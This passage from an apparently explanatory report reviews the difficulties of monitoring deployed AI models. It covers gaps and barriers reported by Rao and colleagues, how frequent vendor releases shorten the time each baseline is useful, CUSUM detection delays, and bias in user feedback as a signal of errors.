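Rao and colleagues distinguish gaps, which are neglected areas, from barriers, which are known obstacles. Under functionality, they name two gaps and three barriers. The gaps are that practitioners lack systematic tools for comparing models, and that they lack established ways to set performance baselines and decide which deviations should trigger a response. The barriers are that drift and declining performance are hard to detect, high-quality correct answers to compare with are scarce, and tracking a system over a long period takes effort.

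These findings describe what practitioners and researchers consider difficult, and the evidence for some of them is slim. Rao and colleagues support the finding on drift with two questions from workshop participants, including one about how to detect when a model becomes stale, and a citation of the paper by Dolin and colleagues. They cite the same paper for the shortage of correct answers.

Participants also said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. A hospital that changes models every few months may have to measure a new baseline each time. The 10 days that a CUSUM chart takes to detect a 2-point fall would then be a substantial part of the time each model is in use.

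User feedback revealed most of the faults at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has its own bias. Participants warned that people tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback, or answer only when unhappy. The number of complaints therefore cannot serve as an error rate, although a sudden rise may still justify an investigation. The open questions listed in NIST's *New Report*, a summary published on 9 March 2026, include how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks.
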